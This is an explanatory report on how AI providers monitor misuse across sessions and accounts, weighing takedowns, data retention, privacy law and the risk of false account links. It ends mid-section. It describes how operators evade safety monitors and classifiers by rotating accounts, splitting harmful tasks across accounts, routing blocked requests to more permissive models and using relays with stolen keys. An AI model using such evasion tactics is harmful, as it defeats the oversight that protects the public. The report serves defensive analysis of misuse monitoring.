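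The monitor groups requests by meaning, so it identifies topics more directly than it identifies operators. It can group strangers who are working on the same thing, and it can separate one operator's requests when they concern different subjects, like the robot builder's batteries and motors.

Liao and colleagues addressed the second problem by training a small embedding model to give similar embeddings to queries that served the same hidden goal, even if their subjects differed. In a test with reworded queries, the model's first ten results contained 64.9% of the other queries with the same goal, compared with 58.8% for the best general-purpose embedding model. The related queries helped language models infer the user's goal. Four language models detected 39–54% of harmful cases when each judged a query alongside one of these results, and 59–77% with five.

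Liao and colleagues then hid the test queries among 50,000 ordinary ones from WildChat. Across five embedding models, the top result had the right goal 84.8–95.7% of the time. When they added five similar-looking queries with other goals for each test query, the figure fell to 68.5–77.2%. With a further 24 competing goals in the collection, it was 51.3–62.2% for harmful test queries.

They concluded that similar-looking queries were a bigger problem than the number of unrelated ones. This is compatible with what Brown and colleagues found in larger volumes of traffic, because a provider with more customers will have more who ask similar questions for different reasons.

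Even perfect results in this test would not show that the same operator sent the matched queries. Liao and colleagues counted a match as correct if two queries served the same goal, but two strangers can share a goal. The second model in the monitor built by Brown and colleagues has a related weakness, because it is instructed to treat similar suspicious steps in different sessions as stronger evidence of misuse than repetition within one session. That makes sense if one operator runs the sessions, but two students doing the same exercise would also make each other look more suspicious.

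How much this matters depends on what the provider does next. It can refuse a request whose answer would complete something dangerous, even if it doesn't know who sent the earlier requests. But it may then refuse an unrelated user who wanted only one harmless part. To ban the other accounts in the group, it needs evidence that they share an operator.

A group can still give the provider a useful list of accounts to investigate. The provider can then narrow the list with an independent feature, such as a rare prompt template, as it would with accounts that share a VPN address.

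### Adding up what one user has obtained

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, starts from a user instead of a topic. For each session, a language model reads only the AI's answers and records which capabilities on a list the user has obtained. Experts write the list in advance by working out what each harmful task requires. Model outputs reveal little about who a user is, but Magnet uses them to track what the user has obtained.

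Suppose a task requires four components, A to D. A 1 in the table means that the user obtained the component in that session.

| Session | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Union | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The union has a 1 wherever any session does. This user has three of the four components, or 75%, so Magnet flags the user if the provider has set the threshold at 75% or lower. Neither the repeat of A nor the empty second session changes the percentage. But the union never shrinks, so a customer with wide interests might gradually collect several components for unrelated reasons, and a company account with many employees would do so faster.

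Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, a balanced mix of attacks and other conversations. Magnet's precision in the table is calculated from its recall and F1.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session judged separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages judged together | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

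Most of the improvement came simply from looking across sessions. Assuming half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught only about five more attacks than the detector that read 20 messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Magnet held up better than that detector when repeated material cluttered a user's history, with recall of 66% versus 43% in the most cluttered test.

The study covered only phishing and a homemade incendiary weapon, and Magnet can recognise only tasks that an expert has already broken down. Magnet also assumes that each user has one user ID, so if an operator has several accounts, someone has to link them before Magnet can add up what the operator has obtained.

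### When one user has several accounts

Other monitors that keep a history for each user have the same limitation. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of harmful questions for *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, an earlier study by the lead author of the cross-account monitor. From 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions, along with some on hacking, that weak models usually got wrong and well-protected models refused. GPT-5 got about 1% of the biology questions right when asked directly. A weak model got about 51% right by combining GPT-5's answers to harmless-looking questions.

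The researchers also tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and judges them together. With a large language model as the judge, the monitor had a 0.86 chance of ranking a random harmful user above a random harmless one, up from 0.71 when the model judged prompts separately. Precision fell when harmful prompts made up a smaller share of a user's history.

In the April 2026 revision, the researchers acknowledge that an operator could rotate between accounts to avoid building up a history. They argue that this burdens the operator, who needs new accounts and perhaps new payment details, and that the switching may itself look unusual. They also suggest that providers could check identities or payments more strictly.

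The argument is reasonable for someone who creates accounts by hand, but less convincing for a customer of a reseller relay, who may be able to switch to another pool of accounts as quickly as Alibaba did. Stricter checks would also do little about stolen keys.

A monitor could instead combine the histories of several accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest that future versions of Magnet could group activity by payment method, device, login token or IP address, which are harder to change than a user ID. Suppose an operator splits a four-part task, obtaining parts A and B through one account, C through a second and D through a third. Separately, the accounts have 50%, 25% and 25% of the task. Linking the first two raises the total to 75%, and linking all three raises it to 100%.

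But the union rule makes false links especially harmful. Suppose 2% of innocent customers have each component, independently of the others. One customer has about a one in six million chance of having all four. If the provider treats 20 unrelated customers behind a shared address as one user, the chance that they have all four between them is about 1.2%. With 200 customers, it is about 93%. A busy office or VPN would therefore usually look like a dangerous user, even if nobody behind the address had more than one component.

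## Does removing a whole network work better than banning single accounts?

Once a provider has linked a group of accounts, it can ban them together instead of one at a time. Suppose an operator has 50 accounts, each running at a fifth of its capacity and costing $5 to replace. Banning one costs the operator $5 and banning 40 costs $200, but even after the larger ban, the remaining ten can handle the whole workload. The work stops only if the provider finds nearly all of the accounts, and it resumes once the operator buys more.

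How long the interruption lasts depends on what the operator loses besides accounts. Replacing accounts may take hours, but finding a new supplier or payment route may take weeks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving booters, websites that knock other sites offline for a fee. When PayPal closed accounts associated with booters in 2017, the booters' revenue fell significantly and they had to switch to cryptocurrency.

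It also matters how soon the provider recognises the operator again:

share of time offline = days needed to return ÷ (days needed to return + days until the next ban)

An operator that returns two days after a ban and then works for 30 days before the next one is offline about 6% of the time. If the provider recognises the new accounts within five days, that share rises to 29%. Features that stay the same after a ban, and so link new accounts to banned ones, are therefore valuable even if the operator can always buy more accounts.

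### The Pyramid of Pain

The Pyramid of Pain, devised by the security analyst David Bianco, ranks the traces attackers leave by how much trouble attackers face when defenders detect each one. The table lists its six levels from the easiest to change to the hardest, with rough equivalents for a model provider.

| Level | Example in a hacking case | Rough equivalent at a model provider |
|---|---|---|
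| File hashes | Fingerprint of a malicious file | Hash of an exact prompt |
| IP addresses | Attacker's server | Proxy or rented server |
| Domain names | Website that controls malware | Domain behind an account's email address |
| Network and host artifacts | Traces a tool leaves in traffic | Request metadata, fixed instructions |
| Tools | Malware | Relay software, agent framework |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | How the attacker enters and searches a network | How the operator divides the work and uses the answers |

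Bianco (2014) argued that attackers' methods reflect their training, and that retraining is probably the hardest thing for them to do, even once. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, likewise say that attackers have a harder time the higher up Bianco's Pyramid of Pain defenders can detect them.

Cases of AI misuse fit the lower levels of the pyramid better than the upper ones. The original pyramid doesn't include accounts, but they belong near the bottom because operators have replaced them within days. At the upper levels, AI can make tools easy to change. The suspected Russian espionage group's agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, and Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted the burden back onto defenders. Methods may be getting easier to change too, since a model can supply knowledge that an attacker once needed training to acquire.

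An operator may find it harder to change what it needs from a model than to change its methods. Zhipu, one of the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accuses of illicit distillation, rotated through 273 accounts in one campaign. When it later tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, safeguards on Fable's answers made the attempt so unproductive that it gave up. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and the best model from one of Anthropic's American competitors, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

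The pyramid also leaves out suppliers and payment routes, which can matter more than anything in the table because many operators may depend on the same reseller.

### What happened after two bans

Anthropic calls the networks that supply many distillers "hydra clusters". These networks spread accounts across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replace each account Anthropic bans. Two cases show how hard it is to cut off access completely.

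Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. If the second pool already existed, Anthropic had either not found it or not yet acted on it. If someone created it after the ban, the banned accounts were easy to replace. The speed of the move suggests that at least some of the accounts were ready before the ban. Registration dates would help show when the pool was created, though a seller might have created accounts months earlier and sold them to Alibaba's suppliers only after the ban.

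The other case is the covert platform for life-sciences researchers that used zero data retention to hide its content. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the platform's relay networks, and alerted other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

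Those subscriptions are evidence that accounts are easy to replace. But the platform's researchers also kept reaching Claude through partners that stored no content, which the May ban had not blocked. Banning all of the developers' accounts would not have stopped the researchers. The developers also changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code. The ban may have reduced the researchers' use of Claude for sensitive work, but their research continued.

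### Storm-2139

Microsoft did more than ban accounts in its case against Storm-2139, a group that resold access to AI services through stolen API keys. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company began investigating in late July 2024, when it found that customers' keys were being used to generate prohibited images. The keys had been stolen from several companies.

Users of the group's service typed requests into a program with a simple interface, and the program passed them to a relay. The relay used stolen keys to send the requests to Microsoft and saved the resulting images on a server rented from Amazon. If Microsoft had cancelled only the keys, the group could have stolen more.

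In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website central to their operation. The news site teiss identified the website as aitism.net and reported evidence that the group had also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Taking down a shared relay could therefore disrupt misuse at several providers, while cancelling a Microsoft key would affect misuse only at Microsoft.

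The seizure also produced new leads. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes members speculating about who the unnamed defendants were and blaming one another. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers about other people in the group, and one email described a relay with more than 3,500 users. A provider would have been very unlikely to learn this from its own logs. But the senders had reason to shift blame, so investigators would need to check their claims. Other people also published the lawyers' personal details.

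In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. Three of the remaining unnamed defendants had allegedly used the service but did not appear to have made prohibited images.

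Microsoft said at the time that it was preparing criminal referrals. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases with entries up to June 2026, reports the seizure but no arrests of Storm-2139 members and no judgment against them. It does report arrests or prison sentences for two other groups.

According to the list, the action cut off the group's revenue, but the list gives no figures for misuse before and after. Several defendants had their own versions of the relay software, so the group, or others like it, could have continued without the website. The case is good evidence that a seizure can reveal more of a network, but weak evidence about how much misuse a seizure prevents.

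### Takedowns that researchers measured

Researchers have measured the effects of takedowns more carefully for other kinds of online crime.

Vu and colleagues studied two waves of police action against booters, using visits to the seized websites, estimates of web traffic, records of tens of millions of attacks and the booters' own statistics. Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Marked for Disruption*, followed three malware operations for a year, using download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, worked with Twitter against 27 sellers of fake accounts, then bought more accounts to test whether those were usable.

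| Action | Immediate effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Police seized 49 booter domains, December 2022 | Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% | Over half the sites returned, in a median of one day; attacks recovered within about six weeks |
| Police seized 13 more booter domains, May 2023 | Little change in attacks | All the booters returned, in a median of two days |
| Authorities redirected and seized servers of the Dorkbot malware, December 2015 | Sharp drop in network activity | Drop was brief, with no visible long-term effect |
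| Russian police arrested operators of Dyre, which the Upatre malware helped spread, and seized equipment, November 2015 | Upatre activity fell sharply | Upatre later changed its domains and delivery methods |
| Authorities redirected traffic from Dridex malware servers, late 2015 | Activity rose during the action | Activity declined gradually in the second half of the study |
| Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of the sellers' fake accounts | 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended | Two weeks later, 54% of newly bought accounts were already suspended |

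The Twitter study is the closest to pivoting. Thomas and colleagues started with about 121,000 accounts they had bought, worked out how each seller registered them, and used those patterns to find several million more. After Twitter suspended almost all of these accounts, only 10% of newly bought accounts worked, but two weeks later 46% did, because the sellers could still register new ones. Thomas and colleagues concluded that Twitter also needed to make registration more expensive and catch fake accounts at sign-up.

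In the booter study, sites that came back under new domains had 80–90% fewer visitors, even though they closely resembled the old ones. Discussions on underground forums also suggested that users felt less safe, and some operators left the market.

A provider that bans a relay's accounts can't expect the relay to lose customers in the same way, because they still visit the same website and may not notice that different accounts now carry their requests. A seizure like Microsoft's is closer to the booter case because customers have to find the service again. Neither action would deter a distilling laboratory in this way, since it has no audience to lose.

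Removing a supplier can affect many operators at once. According to Microsoft's list, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after the company seized the infrastructure of Storm-1152, which had created around 750 million fake Microsoft accounts. That is a large drop, but the list does not include how long it lasted or how Microsoft measured it.

None of these studies compared removing a whole network with banning the same accounts one by one. The larger wave of booter seizures had a bigger effect than the smaller one, but the smaller one came second, after operators had had five months to adapt. The three malware cases differed in too many ways to show which tactic worked best. Ife and colleagues cite an earlier study of botnets (networks of infected computers), which found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, but that the effects of those that included seizures seemed to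 last longest.

The evidence supports large takedowns as a way to interrupt misuse, but a provider should expect to repeat them. In some of Microsoft's cases, court-appointed monitors have let the company disable new infrastructure as it appeared. An operator who returns in a day then has much less time before the next interruption.

### Extending the search to other companies

Operators often use several companies' services, as the dating-app studio did. OpenAI explains in its February 2026 summary that it publishes findings partly because operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Another company can search its own records for a published indicator of compromise and use any match as a new seed.

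Indicators can go out of date quickly. The people behind Dorkbot replaced almost all of its files every week, so a list of file hashes would have been nearly useless a week later. Weekly turnover reached 80% for Upatre and 60% for Dridex. At a steady 60%, only 16% of the original files would still be in use after two weeks.

Those figures are for malware files; addresses and domains may last longer. Still, Anthropic's September 2026 report lists a dating-app proxy that the company had observed in April. By September, the address may have been more useful for searching old records than for blocking new traffic, and those records may have been incomplete. According to Microsoft's complaint, the Azure OpenAI Service keeps prompts for up to 30 days. A provider with the same limit would have deleted the April prompts long before September, though it might still have account and network records.

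Companies can also send each other findings directly, which is faster and lets them share details they would not publish. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the publisher names listed for the dating apps in their app stores. Apple and Google could then use records that Anthropic did not have to look for other apps from the same publishers. Anthropic also shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

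Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The agreement makes sharing easier, but an actual case is stronger evidence of useful cooperation. In one such case, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan political campaign.

Companies could compare some records using private set intersection, in which two companies encrypt their lists and learn only which entries appear on both. Exchanging hashes instead would not protect IP addresses well. The older and still common format has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer could hash them all and look up which address matches each hash.

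Anthropic did not say in its February post whether it uses private matching when sharing information. Private matching works best for exact details such as addresses, phone numbers and cards, many of which operators can replace easily. It also does not prevent false links, for example between customers of the same VPN.

### Banning now or watching longer

Banning one account warns the operator, who may then change whatever investigators were using to find the others. If the provider waits, it may find more of the network, but the misuse continues.

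Suppose an operator has 100 equally harmful accounts and the provider knows about 60. The provider finds five more each day it watches, and any account it misses will run for another 20 days.

| Choice | Harm while watching | Harm from missed accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban 60 accounts today | 0 | 40 accounts × 20 days | 800 account-days |
| Watch for five days, then ban 85 | 100 accounts × 5 days | 15 accounts × 20 days | 800 account-days |

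The two choices cause equal harm here. Waiting is better only if missed accounts would survive for more than 20 days, for example because an early ban made them harder to find. The calculation also assumes that the operator doesn't replace banned accounts. If the operator can get new ones within days, a complete map of the old ones is much less useful.

The harm from waiting varies widely. The dating-app personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen credential to full control of one victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so waiting even a day could be too long in such a case. Distillation usually harms the provider more gradually, so there may be more time to investigate. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the laboratory released the model it was training, which let Anthropic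 observe the whole process from data collection to release. Anthropic does not say that it delayed any bans to do so.

Police have sometimes monitored one criminal service while shutting down another. Vu and colleagues describe how users of AlphaBay, an illegal online market, moved to a rival called Hansa after police seized AlphaBay, not knowing that Dutch police were monitoring Hansa's server. When the server later moved to Lithuania, investigators found it through a payment from a Bitcoin address in the old server's logs, which linked the old and new servers.

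Britain's National Crime Agency used a less harmful version of this tactic against booters. Before the December 2022 seizures, it set up fake booter sites, let people register, and then warned them that booter attacks were illegal. This let the agency identify potential customers without carrying out attacks for them. Vu and colleagues note that such police-run services raise concerns about entrapment and unintended harm.

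A model provider can sometimes keep investigating while it refuses dangerous requests. Anthropic discovered the life-sciences platform after its safety classifier blocked a request for help with a virology grant application. The classifier blocked every exchange about that application, so Anthropic could trace the request without providing the help. But refusals can also alert an operator. The platform's developers knew Claude was blocking their customers' requests and built a way to send the blocked requests to a competitor's model.

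When someone steals an API key, the provider can immediately tell the owner and cancel the key, then continue the investigation from the records it already has. Leaving the key active might reveal more about the thief, but the owner would pay for the attacks in the meantime.

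## What does linking accounts cost in privacy and in wrongful bans?

An investigator can search old records only if the provider kept them, and most of those records describe people who have done nothing wrong. The search covers their records too, because nobody can tell that a prompt template is rare without checking how many innocent customers use it. In the earlier example of a VPN address, the analyst had to compare the prompts of 4,980 unrelated accounts to identify one operator's 20 accounts.

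A full search needs registration, payment and network records as well as prompts and answers, and the provider has to keep all of them before anyone knows which accounts matter. Suppose an operator sends the same number of requests every day for 90 days before the provider notices. If the provider deletes prompts after 30 days, investigators can read only the last third of the operator's prompts.

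### How long providers keep prompts

The table gives the standard terms for API customers, from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, OpenAI's API documentation and Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

| Service | Ordinary prompts and answers | Suspected misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged text, up to 7 years for classifier scores |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it, or if reasonably necessary to protect OpenAI's services or other people |
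| Google Gemini API | 55 days | Authorised employees may review flagged text |

Zero data retention removes most, but not all, of this storage. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may still keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. Zero data retention also doesn't cover some features. For example, Anthropic still stores batch jobs for 29 days.

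OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a customer for certain models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store and read text that its classifiers flag, but it has to notify the customer in writing first. This notice is fair to customers who have done nothing wrong, though it also warns anyone who is misusing the models.

These arrangements are for approved business customers. Zero data retention never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

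In June 2026, Anthropic tightened its terms for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for data from these models on every platform, including other companies' clouds. Google tells its cloud customers that they must share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic says the stored data stays in Google's environment. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's monitoring software reads the data there.

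### The argument over mandatory retention

Anthropic argues that its classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by examining many requests together. OpenAI also wants some context over time, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The cases in earlier sections support both companies. The group that attacked about 50 organisations divided its work among many agents, and the covert life-sciences platform used zero data retention to hide its researchers' questions.

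Those cases are weaker support for a special rule for the most capable models. Except for one distillation campaign, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models, possibly because their safeguards kept attackers away. The main reason to watch these models more closely is therefore how much damage a successful attack could do.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, sets out the main objections. Neither company had disclosed its specific criteria for deciding that something is unsafe, so customers couldn't predict when a reviewer might read their prompts. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning and didn't want to expose its private questions.

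Stored data can also end up with people other than the provider. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, raised a similar worry about Google's logs, which the company may use for "required legal or regulatory disclosures". This objection is strong because it applies even if the provider behaves perfectly. A court can order a provider to keep data it promised to delete after 30 days. A provider can avoid this risk by never storing the prompts.

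### Leaving the data with the customer

Anthropic and OpenAI have since built systems that examine many requests together without giving their staff access to the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describe the designs.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
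|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's storage, or OpenAI's with keys the customer controls |
| Who reads it | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| Who gets alerts | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only category and severity |

Anthropic's system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system's alerts contain no prompts or answers, and that customers can feed them into their existing security software.

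Alerting the customer works well when a key has been stolen, because the key's owner can recognise unfamiliar work faster than Anthropic could. But the alert backfires if the customer is the operator behind the misuse, because it shows them what the software noticed. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which should reduce that risk.

It's less clear how well these systems can link accounts at different organisations. In its announcement, Anthropic promises monitoring across accounts but doesn't say whether the software compares one customer's data with another's. Without that comparison, an operator with accounts at two companies would look like two unrelated customers. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and keeps all the data in its own environment, which would make a link to an account elsewhere even harder to find.

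OpenAI's design creates a problem for appeals. Its staff may decide whether to act on an alert without seeing the conversation behind it. A customer who disagrees can share the relevant text, but a law firm or hospital may have chosen zero data retention because it isn't allowed to share that text.

The DeepLearning.AI article also objects that keeping employees from reading data doesn't make it private, since the company's software still reads it. At the time, neither company had published technical details or an independent audit, though OpenAI has since released a technical white paper. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, lists appeals and software updates among the remaining challenges. A company could use an update to change what the software looks for after a customer has approved it.

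### Clio and the gap between a pattern and an account

A provider can also study usage in aggregate. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out what people use Claude for without having staff read individual conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such systems, describes its main steps:

1. A language model describes each conversation, for example by summarising what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
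2. Clio groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. It removes groups with too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users, and a model summarises the rest.
4. Another model checks each summary for personal information and scores it from 1 (direct identifiers, such as names) to 5 (only general details).

The original system also arranges the groups into a hierarchy. It needs both minimums in the third step because 50 conversations could all come from one person. The minimums also hide small operations. If an operator held two conversations from each of 20 accounts, the minimums would hide the resulting group of 40.

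Anthropic tested Clio's privacy protections before publishing the system and audits them regularly. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges two remaining risks. A summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it, though the tests suggested this was unlikely. Personal details could also get past several safeguards, especially if the safeguards tend to fail on the same material. Suppose four safeguards each miss 5% of personal details. About six details in a million would get past all four if the failures were independent, but 5% would if the same unusual wording defeated every safeguard.

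Anthropic can see from Clio's output that hundreds of people are asking for nearly identical product reviews, but an investigator also needs to know which accounts they used. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it reported that the system had exposed a network of automated accounts writing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules. Anthropic removed the accounts, so somebody had to trace the pattern back to the people behind it. For safety investigations, Anthropic lets a small number of authorised staff see Clio's results. Users' privacy then depends on who has access and what they may do with it, and Clio's minimum group sizes no longer protect anyone.

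### Ten thousand false links

Suppose a provider with 100 million accounts uses a test that finds 80% of the accounts offenders run but also wrongly links 0.01% of innocent accounts to a banned operator. The test would wrongly link about 10,000 accounts, or 10,000 people if each account belongs to one person.

| Offenders' accounts | Correctly linked | Wrongly linked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
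| 100 | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 800 | about 10,000 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | about 10,000 | 44% |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | about 10,000 | 89% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. Only the number of offenders' accounts changes, and the provider doesn't know that number.

If 100 of the 10,000 wrongly linked accounts belong to companies with 200 users each, and the rest have one user each, banning them all would cut off nearly 30,000 people. If the provider runs the test every week and the errors fall on accounts at random each time, it would wrongly link about 519,000 accounts in a year. If the same accounts are wrongly linked every time, the total stays at 10,000, but those customers may lose access again after each successful appeal.

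### Who is most likely to be linked by mistake

Errors like these tend to fall on the same kinds of people.

| Group | Why their accounts match | What could clear them |
|---|---|---|
| VPN users | Strangers share an address | Different payment records, working hours and subjects |
| Offices and universities | People share addresses, devices and tasks | The institution can confirm who they are |
| Households | Relatives or flatmates share a card, address and device | Separate habits and histories |
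| Evaluation teams | Several accounts send the same test questions | A known benchmark or a project declared in advance |
| Victims of stolen keys | The thief's requests are in their account | A sudden change of address and type of work |

If VPN users hold 5% of the 100 million accounts but receive 60% of the 10,000 false links, their error rate is 0.12%, nearly 30 times the rate for everyone else. The platform-wide rate of 0.01% would not show this difference. Some of these users are journalists or dissidents who need a VPN for their safety. Mobile networks can cause the same problem for people who never chose to share an address, because many operators put large numbers of subscribers behind a single IP address.

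People in shared households may find it hardest to clear themselves. A student can ask the university for help, but someone whose flatmate ran a scam shares an address and perhaps a computer with the flatmate, and has nobody independent to confirm who typed what.

Retention and linking both cause problems for evaluation teams. The ARC Prize Foundation avoided Fable 5 to protect its questions, and Khilar's monitor flagged simulated benchmark runs about as often as it flagged distillation. A more accurate test wouldn't help victims of stolen keys, because their accounts really are linked to the attacks.

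### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to providers that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. It protects people rather than companies, but a company's account usually contains data about its employees and customers.

Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. For linking accounts, it would probably rely on its legitimate interests under Article 6. It must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that users' rights don't outweigh it. The regulation's introduction lists fraud prevention and network security as examples, so providers should meet the first condition easily, but it is harder to show that they need the data. Checking whether a banned customer's card appears on other accounts is a narrow search, while comparing every customer's writing style is much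 more intrusive and, as the earlier tests showed, produces mostly false matches.

Purpose limitation restricts the reuse of data. If a provider collects a card number to take payment and also wants to use it for security checks, it has to tell customers so when it collects the number, or show that the new use is compatible with the original one.

Prompts can also reveal a user's health, religion, sexuality or political opinions. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing such data unless a specific exception applies, and a company's legitimate interests are not one. This can restrict investigations of influence operations, because an investigator may have to sort accounts by political content.

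Scoring accounts by behaviour or writing style probably counts as profiling under the GDPR, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The GDPR allows profiling, but people can object when a company's legal basis for it is legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims.

Stricter rules apply when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 of the GDPR allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome.

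Amsterdam's Court of Appeal applied this rule to Uber in 2023, after the company deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their role was more than symbolic. A provider whose reviewers approve every link the software flags could lose on the same grounds. However, losing access to an AI model may not be as serious as losing a driver's income. It might be for a freelance programmer, while a casual user could switch to another company.

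It is also not yet clear whether regulators or courts would allow a provider to compare business customers' data at all. Anthropic describes itself as the data processor for its API, which under the GDPR means it handles personal data on the customer's instructions. A processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes responsible for that use as a controller. Comparing one customer's prompts with another's to protect the platform looks like the provider's own purpose, though contracts may authorise it.

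The EU's Digital Services Act gives users clearer rights to an explanation and an appeal, but only on some services. A hosting service, which stores information at a user's request, must explain why it suspended an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms, including the facts it relied on and any automated tools it used. Online platforms, which also make users' content public, must accept free complaints for at least six months and can't decide them using software alone. Small companies are exempt from the complaints rules.

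A chatbot that saves conversations may well be a hosting service. A model API that returns an answer and stores nothing looks much less like one, and it publishes nothing. Business customers could lose the most from a wrongful ban, yet they may have no right to appeal beyond what their contract gives them.

When a provider must give an explanation, it has to decide how specific to be. "Linked to banned accounts" is too vague to contest, but revealing the exact feature that linked the accounts could help an operator avoid detection. A provider could instead name the type of evidence, such as payment records, which would let the customer explain a shared card. Whether that would satisfy the act is also untested.

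### Passing findings to other companies and the police

A false link does more damage if the provider shares it with other companies. If the provider wrongly bans a customer and three other companies do the same because of the shared link, the customer loses four accounts, and the four bans may look like independent evidence of guilt.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to share personal data and may share only what the purpose requires. An IP address that only the operator used is therefore much easier to justify sharing than a VPN address with thousands of users. Article 10 also restricts how private companies handle data about criminal offences, which could limit shared lists of suspected criminals. Further rules apply when data leaves the EU.

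Providers have more freedom to report crimes. The GDPR's introduction treats giving the authorities data about possible crimes as a legitimate interest in individual cases, but this doesn't permit providers to hand over data on everyone in a cluster. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

The US Stored Communications Act limits when companies that carry or store messages for the public may voluntarily disclose the contents of those messages, but it allows disclosure in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, and to protect the provider's own rights or property. It is uncertain how the act applies to conversations with an AI model.

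### Identity checks

A provider can ask account owners to prove who they are instead of inferring that two accounts have the same owner. When OpenAI introduced identity checks for some API organisations in 2025, it required a government-issued ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. An operator with 50 organisations would have needed 50 people's documents to verify them all at once. A check could also help innocent people, since two flatmates can show that they are different customers.

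The identity check identifies only the person who presented the document, who may be working for someone else. It also excludes people who lack an accepted document or have good reason to stay anonymous, and thieves target the documents. Discord, a chat service, disclosed in October 2025 that a breach at a contractor may have exposed ID photos that about 70,000 users had sent to appeal decisions about their age.

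A provider can reduce these harms by asking for a document only from the owners of accounts that other evidence has linked to misuse, and by deleting the document once it has recorded the result. In the example with 1,000 offenders' accounts, it would ask the owners of about 10,800 accounts instead of 100 million. About 10,000 of those 10,800 accounts would belong to innocent people, so the provider shouldn't treat a refusal as proof of guilt.

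### How much the safeguards would help

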